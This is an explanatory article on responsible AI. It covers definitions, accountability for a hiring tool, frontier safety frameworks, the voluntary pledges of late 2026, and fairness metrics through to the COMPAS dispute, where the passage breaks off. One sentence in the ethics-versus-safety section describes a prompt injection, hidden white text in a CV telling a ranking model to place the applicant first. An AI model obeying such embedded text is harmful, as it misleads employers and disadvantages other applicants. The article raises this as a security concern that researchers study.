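# Responsible AI: what it requires in practice and whether its absence could cause severe harm to society

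## What "responsible AI" means

Responsible AI means the practices and governance intended to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, fair, beneficial and accountable. Companies use the term for their principles and the teams that apply them, governments use it in policy, and researchers treat it as a field of study. The practices range from testing a model for bias before release to giving rejected loan applicants someone to complain to.

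A widely used definition comes from *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute's definition takes in any practice or form of governance "designed to" make AI work as intended, benefit people, and treat them safely and fairly. It sorts the practices into three layers: what a system should achieve (fairness, privacy, factual accuracy), how people control its risks (security, safety, robustness), and who is accountable when something goes wrong (liability, human oversight, appeals).

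The definition covers practices "designed to" achieve certain aims, whether or not they succeed. A company can follow every practice on the list and still release a harmful system, and a careless company can avoid harm by luck. The aims also conflict with each other. Stanford HAI points to recent research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, and notes that no framework exists for settling such trade-offs. Two companies could therefore both follow the definition faithfully and build quite different products.

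### Who answers for a hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A retailer with 400 applications for one post buys it, and the retailer's recruiter reads only the top 40. The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds the system (called the "provider" in EU law). The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The 400 applicants are the affected people. They did not choose the tool and may not know it exists.

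Each of them knows something the others do not. The developer chose the examples used to train the tool to recognize a good application, and can test the tool on thousands of applications at once. The retailer decided that nobody would read past number 40, and the developer may never find this out. An applicant may know that illness caused a two-year gap in employment, but sees only a rejection.

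Stanford HAI uses a case like this to illustrate human oversight. The employer should have a person review every adverse decision, tell candidates that it uses AI, explain the main factors, and offer a way to ask for reconsideration. Reviewing every adverse decision would require the recruiter to look at the 360 applications that the retailer bought the tool to avoid reading. All four duties fall on the deployer, but explaining the main factors takes knowledge that probably only the developer has. The institute treats as an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable.

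Many developers build their products on another company's general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and is shared by many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. The hiring company may have written little more than a set of instructions and a user interface for somebody else's model. A flaw in that model can affect a hospital, a bank and a retailer at once, and the company that trained it may not know that anyone uses it to rank job applicants.

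### From company principles to frontier models

*The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the field for a British research programme, dates the term "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began to use it for research on making their products fit social expectations. The concerns behind the term are older, and between 2016 and 2018 journalists and researchers exposed problems with AI in recruiting, facial recognition, criminal sentencing and the profiling of voters. Academic interest also grew quickly, from 10 articles with both "AI" and "ethics" in their titles in 2015 to 342 in 2020.

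Companies then published their own principles. In January 2018, Microsoft announced six, including fairness and accountability, in *The Future Computed* (Smith and Shum, 2018). Google published seven the same year, called them "concrete standards", and listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons.

Governments took up the subject in 2019. In April, an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. In May, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which now has 47 adherents. In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*,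 though it is not binding.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 shifted the focus of the promises. Earlier texts dealt with AI in general, and the cases behind them mostly involved systems with one job, such as scoring defendants or matching faces. From 2023, the most prominent commitments concerned frontier models. Seven American companies made voluntary promises at the White House in July 2023, including testing before release, and sixteen companies from several countries signed a further set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Binding law came more slowly, and the EU's AI Act is the fullest example. Tollon and Vallor record that Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and they describe other companies and governments retreating from earlier commitments as they compete for the AI market.

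### Ethics, trustworthiness and safety

Three terms overlap with responsible AI, and writers often use them interchangeably. The broadest is AI ethics, the study of right and wrong in building and using AI, including whether a given system should be built at all. Tollon and Vallor speculate that one reason Microsoft, Google and the consultancy Accenture may have preferred "responsible" is that ethics sounds like an endless argument, whereas responsibility sounds like something staff can fulfil with the right checklist and tools. The two terms do differ, because a project can follow every procedure and still be monstrous. In a satirical 2019 paper, Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin imagined an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into food, and improved it until it was fair, accountable and transparent.

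Responsible AI describes the conduct of the people around an AI system, while trustworthy AI describes the system itself. Microsoft defines responsible AI as the steps it takes to make AI systems trustworthy. The survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) makes a similar distinction, saying that trustworthy AI concentrates on the technology, while responsible AI also places requirements on users and on those who govern. The distinction is less clear in everyday use. The OECD calls its 2019 text principles for trustworthy AI, but it titled its 2026 guidance on applying them to business "Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI". A literature review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found authors using "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" interchangeably, even though these three labels and "human-centred AI" had only 24% of the defining terms it collected in common.

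The border with AI safety is the most disputed. Safety researchers mostly study how capable systems fail, how people could misuse them, and how humans might lose control of them, while ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that AI already causes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats responsible AI as covering both fields. The hiring tool shows why that makes sense. An ethics researcher would ask whether it marks down older applicants, a safety researcher would ask whether an applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first, and the retailer needs to know both.

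The two groups of researchers nevertheless work largely apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from the two fields, used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns, and found that 95.4% did not engage with them substantively. The figure is approximate, since the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's outlook outright, and some topics, such as recognising blurred images, give researchers no particular reason to discuss discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. Their data also show that the divide is a little less sharp than this suggests, since 51% of authors with at least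 two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints behind the separation. Critics of safety research say attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people AI is harming now. Critics of ethics research say calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

The choice of word can also be political. During the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the education company DeepLearning.AI published a letter, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, which argued for replacing "safety" with "responsible" on the grounds that AI is not inherently unsafe. That argument fits the hiring tool, where much depends on how the retailer uses the ranking, but it fits less well when a system fails in ways its user neither intended nor could have noticed.

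OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes far more about safety than about ethics. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website from 2015 to mid-2025. Only 16 articles contained "ethics" or a related word. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. Some of that rise may reflect a larger volume of articles, but volume cannot explain why ethics was mentioned only 7 times in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues see this as ethics washing, which means publicising ethical commitments to gain trust or avert regulation without changing conduct. The counts cannot establish that, because how often a company writes "ethics" does not show whether it does things like test for bias.

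### What gives a promise force

To find out whether a commitment has changed conduct, one has to look beyond the announcement. Suppose the developer of the hiring tool publicly promises that its rankings treat men and women fairly. Applicants can rely on that promise only if it is backed by a procedure, a check, and a consequence. The procedure is that before each release, staff compare how often equally qualified men and women reach the top tenth of the ranking, using a limit on the gap set in advance. The check is that people who did not build the tool get the data and repeat the comparison. The consequence is that if the gap is too large, someone has the power to stop the release, fine the company, or make the retailer reconsider the people it turned down.

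A developer's promise to build AI responsibly has no force unless it is backed by a procedure, an independent check and a consequence for failure. Without a procedure, staff who want to keep the promise do not know what to do. Without an independent check, the developer judges its own work. Even a damning audit report changes little if nobody has to act on it. The auditor also needs a promise or a law to measure the developer against.

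A conscientious developer may run the comparison even if nobody checks, and applicants will be better off for it. But applicants cannot tell that developer from one that only claims to run it, and ethics washing depends on this confusion.

The chain can also break between organisations. The developer tested the top tenth of the ranking, which happens to match the retailer's 40 out of 400. A second customer that reads only the top 2% is relying on the ranking at a cutoff nobody has tested.

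The OECD's 2026 guidance for business follows a similar sequence. A company should write responsible conduct into its policies, identify possible harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on what it did, and help repair the damage where appropriate. The first step corresponds to the promise and the next two to the procedure. Tracking and reporting are a partial check, since the company does both itself. Repair is one kind of consequence, and the OECD observes that other frameworks cover it less thoroughly than the earlier steps. The guidance is voluntary and gives no one the power to enforce these steps.

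### What it means for responsible AI to be absent

People who say responsible AI is missing may mean different things. Sometimes an organisation has made no commitment at all. This is becoming less common. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. A company that withdraws a promise, as Google did over weapons, also has no commitment on that issue.

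In other cases, firms make a commitment but don't carry it out. Paul de Laat found in 2021 that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete steps to apply them. Tollon and Vallor cite this result as a reason to worry about ethics washing. Counting policies therefore overstates how much firms do in practice, perhaps by a lot.

An organisation may also do what it promised without anyone outside being able to check the work or compel it to continue. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their general-purpose models, and according to Stanford HAI the average score dropped from 58 to 40 in 2025. A company with a low score may still have run its tests, but outsiders cannot find out whether it did, or whether it later stops.

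The distinction matters when judging whether a lack of responsible AI causes harm. An untested hiring tool may well rank people unfairly. A tool that its developer tests carefully in private may do no harm, but people have no protection if the developer stops testing.

### Three questions about severe harm

Severe harm to society here means harm that is very large, hard to reverse, or damaging to institutions that many people depend on. If one retailer's model ranks job applicants badly, the harm is serious for the people it shuts out but falls well short of that definition. If most large employers used the same general-purpose model, and it marked down the same people everywhere, the harm could be severe.

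The claim depends on three questions. The first is whether serious harms occur where safeguards are missing. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or repair harm from an AI system. Such harms alone would not prove the claim, because the missing safeguard may not have caused them. For example, the retailer's recruiters may have been just as unfair before they had the tool.

It therefore matters whether safeguards reduce the harms. A human reviewer who approves whatever the tool recommends is formally a safeguard, but adding one would not change the outcomes for the applicants.

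Other things might also reduce these harms. Discrimination law applied to employers long before anyone sold them ranking software. Lawsuits, competitors with better products, customer complaints, or a decision not to use the tool might also help. The more these reduce the harms, the less depends on responsible AI in particular.

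## What the commitments promise

Most commitments on AI take one of two forms. Lists of principles describe what every AI system should be like, whether it ranks job applicants or steers a car. The companies training the most capable models also write their own frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and promise safeguards once a model acquires them. Both forms can be precise, or so vague that they promise almost nothing.

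### What the principles ask of a team

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) breaks its three layers into 14 dimensions and gives an example of the work each involves. Nine concern what a system should achieve. For validity and reliability, a team sets a target accuracy and a failure limit before launch, tests the system against both, and keeps checking once people are using it. For fairness, a bank compares approval and error rates across groups of customers and acts on the gaps before deploying a credit-scoring model. Privacy means giving people a say over their data, such as by letting messaging app users stop the company from training models on their conversations. Data stewardship requires records of where the data came from and who may use it.

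Transparency and explainability require different work. A city that uses a model to decide where to send its inspectors provides transparency by publishing a plain description of the model and keeping enough records for an auditor to replay its training. Explainability means giving the reasons for a single decision, such as telling a merchant why a fraud detector flagged one payment. The rest of this layer covers factuality (publishing how often a language model makes things up), human autonomy (having a well-being chatbot tell users it is not a person) and the environment (measuring the energy and water that large training runs consume).

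Three dimensions concern risk control. Security protects a system from intruders and misuse. Safety means anticipating what could go wrong and preparing for it, such as by having an industrial control system return to manual operation when its readings pass a set limit. Robustness is the ability to cope with unusual conditions, such as a storm that disrupts a food company's demand forecast.

The accountability layer has two dimensions, which largely determine what happens to someone a system has harmed. Under the first, accountability and liability, a company names an owner for the system, records who can approve a release, and prepares to investigate incidents, notify users and pay compensation. The second, human oversight and contestability, lets people challenge a decision, as when the rejected applicant asks the retailer to reconsider.

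Nearly every entry lets the developer set its own numerical targets. A developer that sets a low accuracy target and reaches it has met the definition. For fairness, privacy and explainability, Stanford HAI finds that the standardised data needed to track progress does not exist, so an outsider would struggle to tell a demanding target from an easy one.

### What 84 guidelines agreed on

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, ethics researchers in Zurich, published the best-known comparison of such lists, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*. They searched the web for documents that set out ethical principles for AI and found 84, mostly from the previous three years. Companies, government agencies, professional bodies and others had issued them. The researchers coded the texts by hand and grouped related terms, so that "explainability" and "disclosure" both counted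 towards transparency.

Eleven principles appeared across the 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in six. No principle appeared in all 84.

The researchers found less agreement on what the words meant. Some documents treated transparency as publishing source code or data, and others as explaining decisions to the people affected. Justice could mean removing bias from a dataset, sharing the benefits of AI widely, or giving people a right to appeal. Few documents defined responsibility. Some held developers responsible, while others named institutions or whole industries. The developer of the hiring tool and the retailer that bought it could both commit to "responsibility" while each believed that the other had accepted it.

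The counts show how often a principle appears, but they are a poor guide to how much weight the documents' authors gave it. The sample was also lopsided. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in 2023. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 each promised to write one. They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

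Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". The three are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without a human.

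OpenAI staff test each new frontier model against these thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, even while still in development, OpenAI promises to halt further work until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The company writes the threshold down before it sees the test results, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. But reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or a "sufficient" safeguard, and the company decides both.

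The framework is also limited to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that ranks older job applicants unfairly would not trigger a safeguard, because discrimination is not among the capabilities the framework tracks. A company may therefore have a strict framework but fairness principles that commit it to little, or the reverse.

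### Three pledges from late 2026

Between late September and early December 2026, leading companies put their names to three joint texts, or helped to write them. On 29 September, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes from the document, it has four points:

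1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

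The White House commitments of July 2023 already included outside testing. According to dig.watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, companies promised internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The 2026 text goes further by having outsiders examine the company's controls as well as its models. Its subject matter looks narrower, because the 2023 clause covered "societal risks" alongside biology and cybersecurity, while the areas named in the 2026 clause all concern weapons and hacking, though the word "like" allows for others.

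The White House announced no mechanism to enforce the commitments, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

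In December the government's AI task force and the companies added deadlines. The internal teams and outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The companies therefore have to hire the evaluators a month before they have to finish the controls those evaluators will assess. That may reflect how long hiring takes, but it is unclear what the early evaluations would measure. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself "nonbinding".

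The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, with the text still open to new endorsements. A slightly later list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

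The verbs in the Paris text indicate how much each passage promises. Developers "commit" to building mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove models' safeguards, and "recognize the importance" of monitoring and of protecting their own researchers. They also "commit" to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits no outside evaluators could argue that it already complies. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

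The Dumfries House Principles are the most general of the three. They came from a September meeting between King Charles III and technology leaders at a Scottish estate, and were published on 4 December by the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists all ten, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Most would have fitted easily into the guidelines that Jobin and her colleagues collected, although none of the ten headings mentions privacy.

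LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories to these principles. But the publisher's announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists most of the same companies as contributors and does not mention signatures. It states that the aim is to frame values and limits for judging future choices, not "to prescribe a regulatory system". The New Statesman reports that Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, responded that companies cannot go on as if they get to decide what happens.

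### Five questions for reading a promise

Such texts differ in whom they bind, what they require and by when, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. They can also cover fewer products than they seem to. In the commitments that companies signed at the White House in 2023, dig.watch shows, clauses that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then released. These clauses therefore excluded GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

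The table applies the questions to a vague clause from the Dumfries House Principles and a specific one from the Joint Commitment.

| Question | "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" (Dumfries House) | Hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the company's controls (Joint Commitment) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound? | No one by name | The six companies that signed |
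| To do what? | Unclear; the sentence describes AI, not anyone's conduct | Have an outsider assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| By when? | No date | 31 December 2026 to hire the auditor; no date for the first assessment |
| Who checks? | No one | The auditor checks the controls; the clause names no one to check the auditor |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

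On 1 January 2027, a journalist could ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one would have no good answer. No such question would show that a company had broken the Dumfries House clause, because almost any developer can say that it designs for safety and honesty. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, made a similar point when he welcomed the principles in remarks published by the Ditchley Foundation. He said it was engineers' job to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring the system as it changes.

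Even the specific clause does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

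### How companies rewrite their promises

A voluntary commitment also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. When Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, it removed the whole list the pledge belonged to, which also ruled out surveillance that broke international norms and technologies that contravened human rights law. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google instead promises human oversight and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

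Google's argument has some merit. A democratic government that cannot buy the best AI may have to rely on worse systems, and a ban on weapons applies even when a country is defending itself. But this supports narrowing the weapons ban more than it supports also deleting the surveillance pledge. Human Rights Watch replied that the reversal showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. The change also made Google's promise harder to test, because outsiders can check whether a company is building weapons more easily than they can settle whether a project has enough oversight.

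OpenAI rewrote its framework two months later, in April 2025. It removed persuasion, such as the mass production of political propaganda, from the list of tracked capabilities and said it would address that risk through its usage rules instead. It also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release raises the danger for everyone, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

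This clause makes each company's promise depend on its least careful competitor. If several developers adopted the same wording, one reckless release could loosen all their commitments at once. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, separately criticized the company for leaving a change out of its published list. The old framework required tests of fine-tuned models, meaning versions given extra training for a particular purpose, and the new one mostly did not.

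Revision can also make a promise stricter, as the dates added to the Joint Commitment did. Companies learn from testing, and a framework written in 2023 could not have anticipated every ability of later models. A reader can judge a revision by asking the same five questions about both versions. Fewer of those questions had clear answers after Google's change, while the December deadlines provided an answer that had been missing.

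### The dispute over voluntary rules

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that better wording would not solve the underlying problem. He compared AI development with medicine, since many AI guidelines borrow their structure from medical ethics. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and their duties to patients come before an employer's interests. They have long-established professional norms and tested ways of applying principles to patient care, and they can lose their licence for betraying a patient. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers have none of these supports. They work for companies with many different aims, often never meet the people their systems affect, and answer to no professional body that can bar them from practising. Agreement on principles might also do harm by hiding disagreements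 about what the principles require.

Part of Mittelstadt's criticism is now dated, because frontier frameworks and audits are attempts at the tested methods he found missing, although their record is short. His point about accountability still applies, since none of the three pledges of late 2026 specifies a penalty. Mittelstadt proposed keeping principles and supporting them with measures such as licences for developers of high-risk AI.

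Supporters of voluntary rules worry that a law written for today's models will be wrong for next year's. Duball reports, for example, that Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September that technological progress had helped to make the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI "obsolete". Companies can amend a voluntary standard in weeks, and the people who understand the models best can write it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an assessment of the Joint Commitment along these lines. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but holds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

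Flexibility is easiest to justify for the technical content of a promise, such as which tests to run and what score should cause concern. It is harder to justify for the consequences of failing a test, because a rule that a company must stop a release after failing its own test would not go out of date when the test changed. Flexibility over consequences mostly benefits the company, which can relax a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

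Some of the companies now accept part of that argument. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published a month after the company signed the Paris Call, says that governments should require testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". Microsoft wants governments to build on the standards industry is already developing, but keep authority over what they require. Under this arrangement, engineers could still update the tests, but a company could no longer opt out of them.

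## How a principle becomes a test, with fairness as the example

Nobody can check the claim "our system is fair" until the team behind the system decides which groups to compare, which errors to count, which data to use and how large a gap to tolerate. The same system can pass or fail depending on these choices.

### What a team has to decide

The test sketched earlier for the hiring tool compares how often equally qualified men and women reach the top tenth of the ranking. It involves several decisions that people could dispute, even though it sounds like common sense.

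The test compares only men with women, so it cannot show whether the tool marks down older applicants. Adding a comparison by age would help, but a tool can treat men and women equally, and old and young equally, and still rank older women too low. Testing every combination of sex, age and ethnicity would catch that, but some groups would be so small that one or two applicants would decide the result.

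The test also covers only qualified people, so the only error it counts is missing a good candidate. The tool can make the opposite error by putting unqualified people in the top tenth. If most of those people are men, women lose places to them and the test does not detect it.

The developer also needs data to judge which applicants are "equally qualified," and might use managers' ratings of people whom earlier customers hired. If those managers underrated women, a tool that reproduces their ratings will pass the test. The ratings also cover only people who were hired, so they don't show how the rejected applicants would have performed.

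Finally, the team needs a limit on the gap. Even a lottery rarely picks exactly the same share of men and women, so almost any system would fail a limit of zero.

### Four measures

The usual fairness measures sort people by whether they meet some criterion, such as being able to do the job, and by whether the system selects them.

- **Selection rate:** of everyone in the group, the share the system selects.
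- **False positive rate (FPR):** of those who do not meet the criterion, the share the system selects anyway.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** of those who meet the criterion, the share the system passes over.
- **Precision:** of those the system selects, the share who meet the criterion.

People in different positions care about different measures. A qualified applicant wants a low false negative rate. The recruiter, who reads only the selected applications, mostly notices precision. The selection rate is the easiest to calculate because it does not require knowing who is qualified, but for the same reason it cannot be used to distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one when the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants.

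### The four-fifths comparison

The best-known limit on the gap comes from US guidelines that date from 1978. Under them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. It generally regards a result below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts one race, sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, which come under other laws.

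Suppose the retailer's 400 applicants are 200 men and 200 women, and the 40 the recruiter reads include 22 men and 18 women. The selection rates are 11% and 9%, a ratio of 82%, so the tool passes. With 23 men and 17 women, the ratio would have been 74% and the tool would have failed. But choosing 40 applicants at random would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, and officials can look at results over a longer period or from similar employers. A gap within the four-fifths limit can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. An employer that fails the comparison can also defend its procedure by showing that it predicts job performance. If another procedure works about as well with less adverse impact, the employer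 should use that one.

Under the guidelines, officials usually start with the whole hiring process, and if that shows no adverse impact, they do not normally expect the employer to examine each stage. A ranking tool that drops too many women could therefore escape attention if interviewers later favoured the women who remained, though this would not help the women it had dropped.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing discrimination law may apply to hiring tools that use AI. New York City's mandatory audits of such tools use a similar ratio. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the federal guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

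### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 people apply from each of two groups. In the first group, 1,000 meet the criterion, and in the second, 400 do. The tool has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 30% for both groups.

In the first group, the tool misses 30% of the 1,000 qualified people and selects the other 700. Its precision is 80%, so those 700 are four-fifths of everyone it selects. It therefore selects 875 people, of whom 175 are unqualified. The group contains 1,000 unqualified people, so the false positive rate is 17.5%.

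In the second group, the tool selects 280 of the 400 qualified people. It therefore selects 350 people in all, including 70 who are unqualified. This group has 1,600 unqualified people, so the false positive rate is only about 4.4%.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Meet the criterion | 1,000 | 400 |
| Selected, and meet it | 700 | 280 |
| Selected, but do not meet it | 175 | 70 |
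| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Selection rate | 43.75% | 17.5% |

An unqualified person in the first group is four times as likely to be selected as one in the second. The second group's selection rate is 40% of the first's, far below the four-fifths threshold. The developer could advertise equal precision while a critic reported both gaps, and both would be telling the truth.

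The same steps give a general formula. Let p be the share of a group that meets the criterion, often called the base rate. The correctly selected people then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct selection there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrongly selected people as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not meet the criterion, gives the false positive rate:

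FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.044, for the second. Only the first term differs, and the developer cannot change it because it depends on the applicants.

The developer could try to equalise the false positive rates by selecting more unqualified people from the second group. Reaching 17.5% would mean selecting 280 unqualified people alongside the 280 qualified ones, so precision in that group would drop to 50%. Equalising selection rates would mean selecting 875 people from a group with only 400 qualified members, so precision could not exceed 46%.

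### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this formula to prove that whenever two groups have different base rates and a system is equally precise for both, its false positive rates or its false negative rates must differ between the groups, except in extreme cases, such as a system that never selects anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the people who score 70% meet the criterion. The second is that people who meet the criterion have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same is true of people who do not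 meet it. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

A little algebra shows why. Call the average score of those who meet the criterion x, and the average score of those who do not y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0, because the rearrangement would then require dividing by zero.

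Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so human recruiters who estimate each applicant's chances would face the same conflict.

Someone therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, and each choice has a drawback. Kleinberg and colleagues point out, for instance, that if scores aren't calibrated, whoever uses them has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A recruiter who learns that a 70% score means less for one group will start discounting that group's scores.

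Not every gap between groups is acceptable, because many are larger than the arithmetic requires. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors in both groups. A developer that attributes a gap to the arithmetic should be able to show how much of it is unavoidable. Equality alone is also a weak standard, because when base rates are equal, a tool that gives everybody the same score meets all three conditions but is useless for choosing anyone.

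### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which examined the tool's use in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. The analysis compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk.

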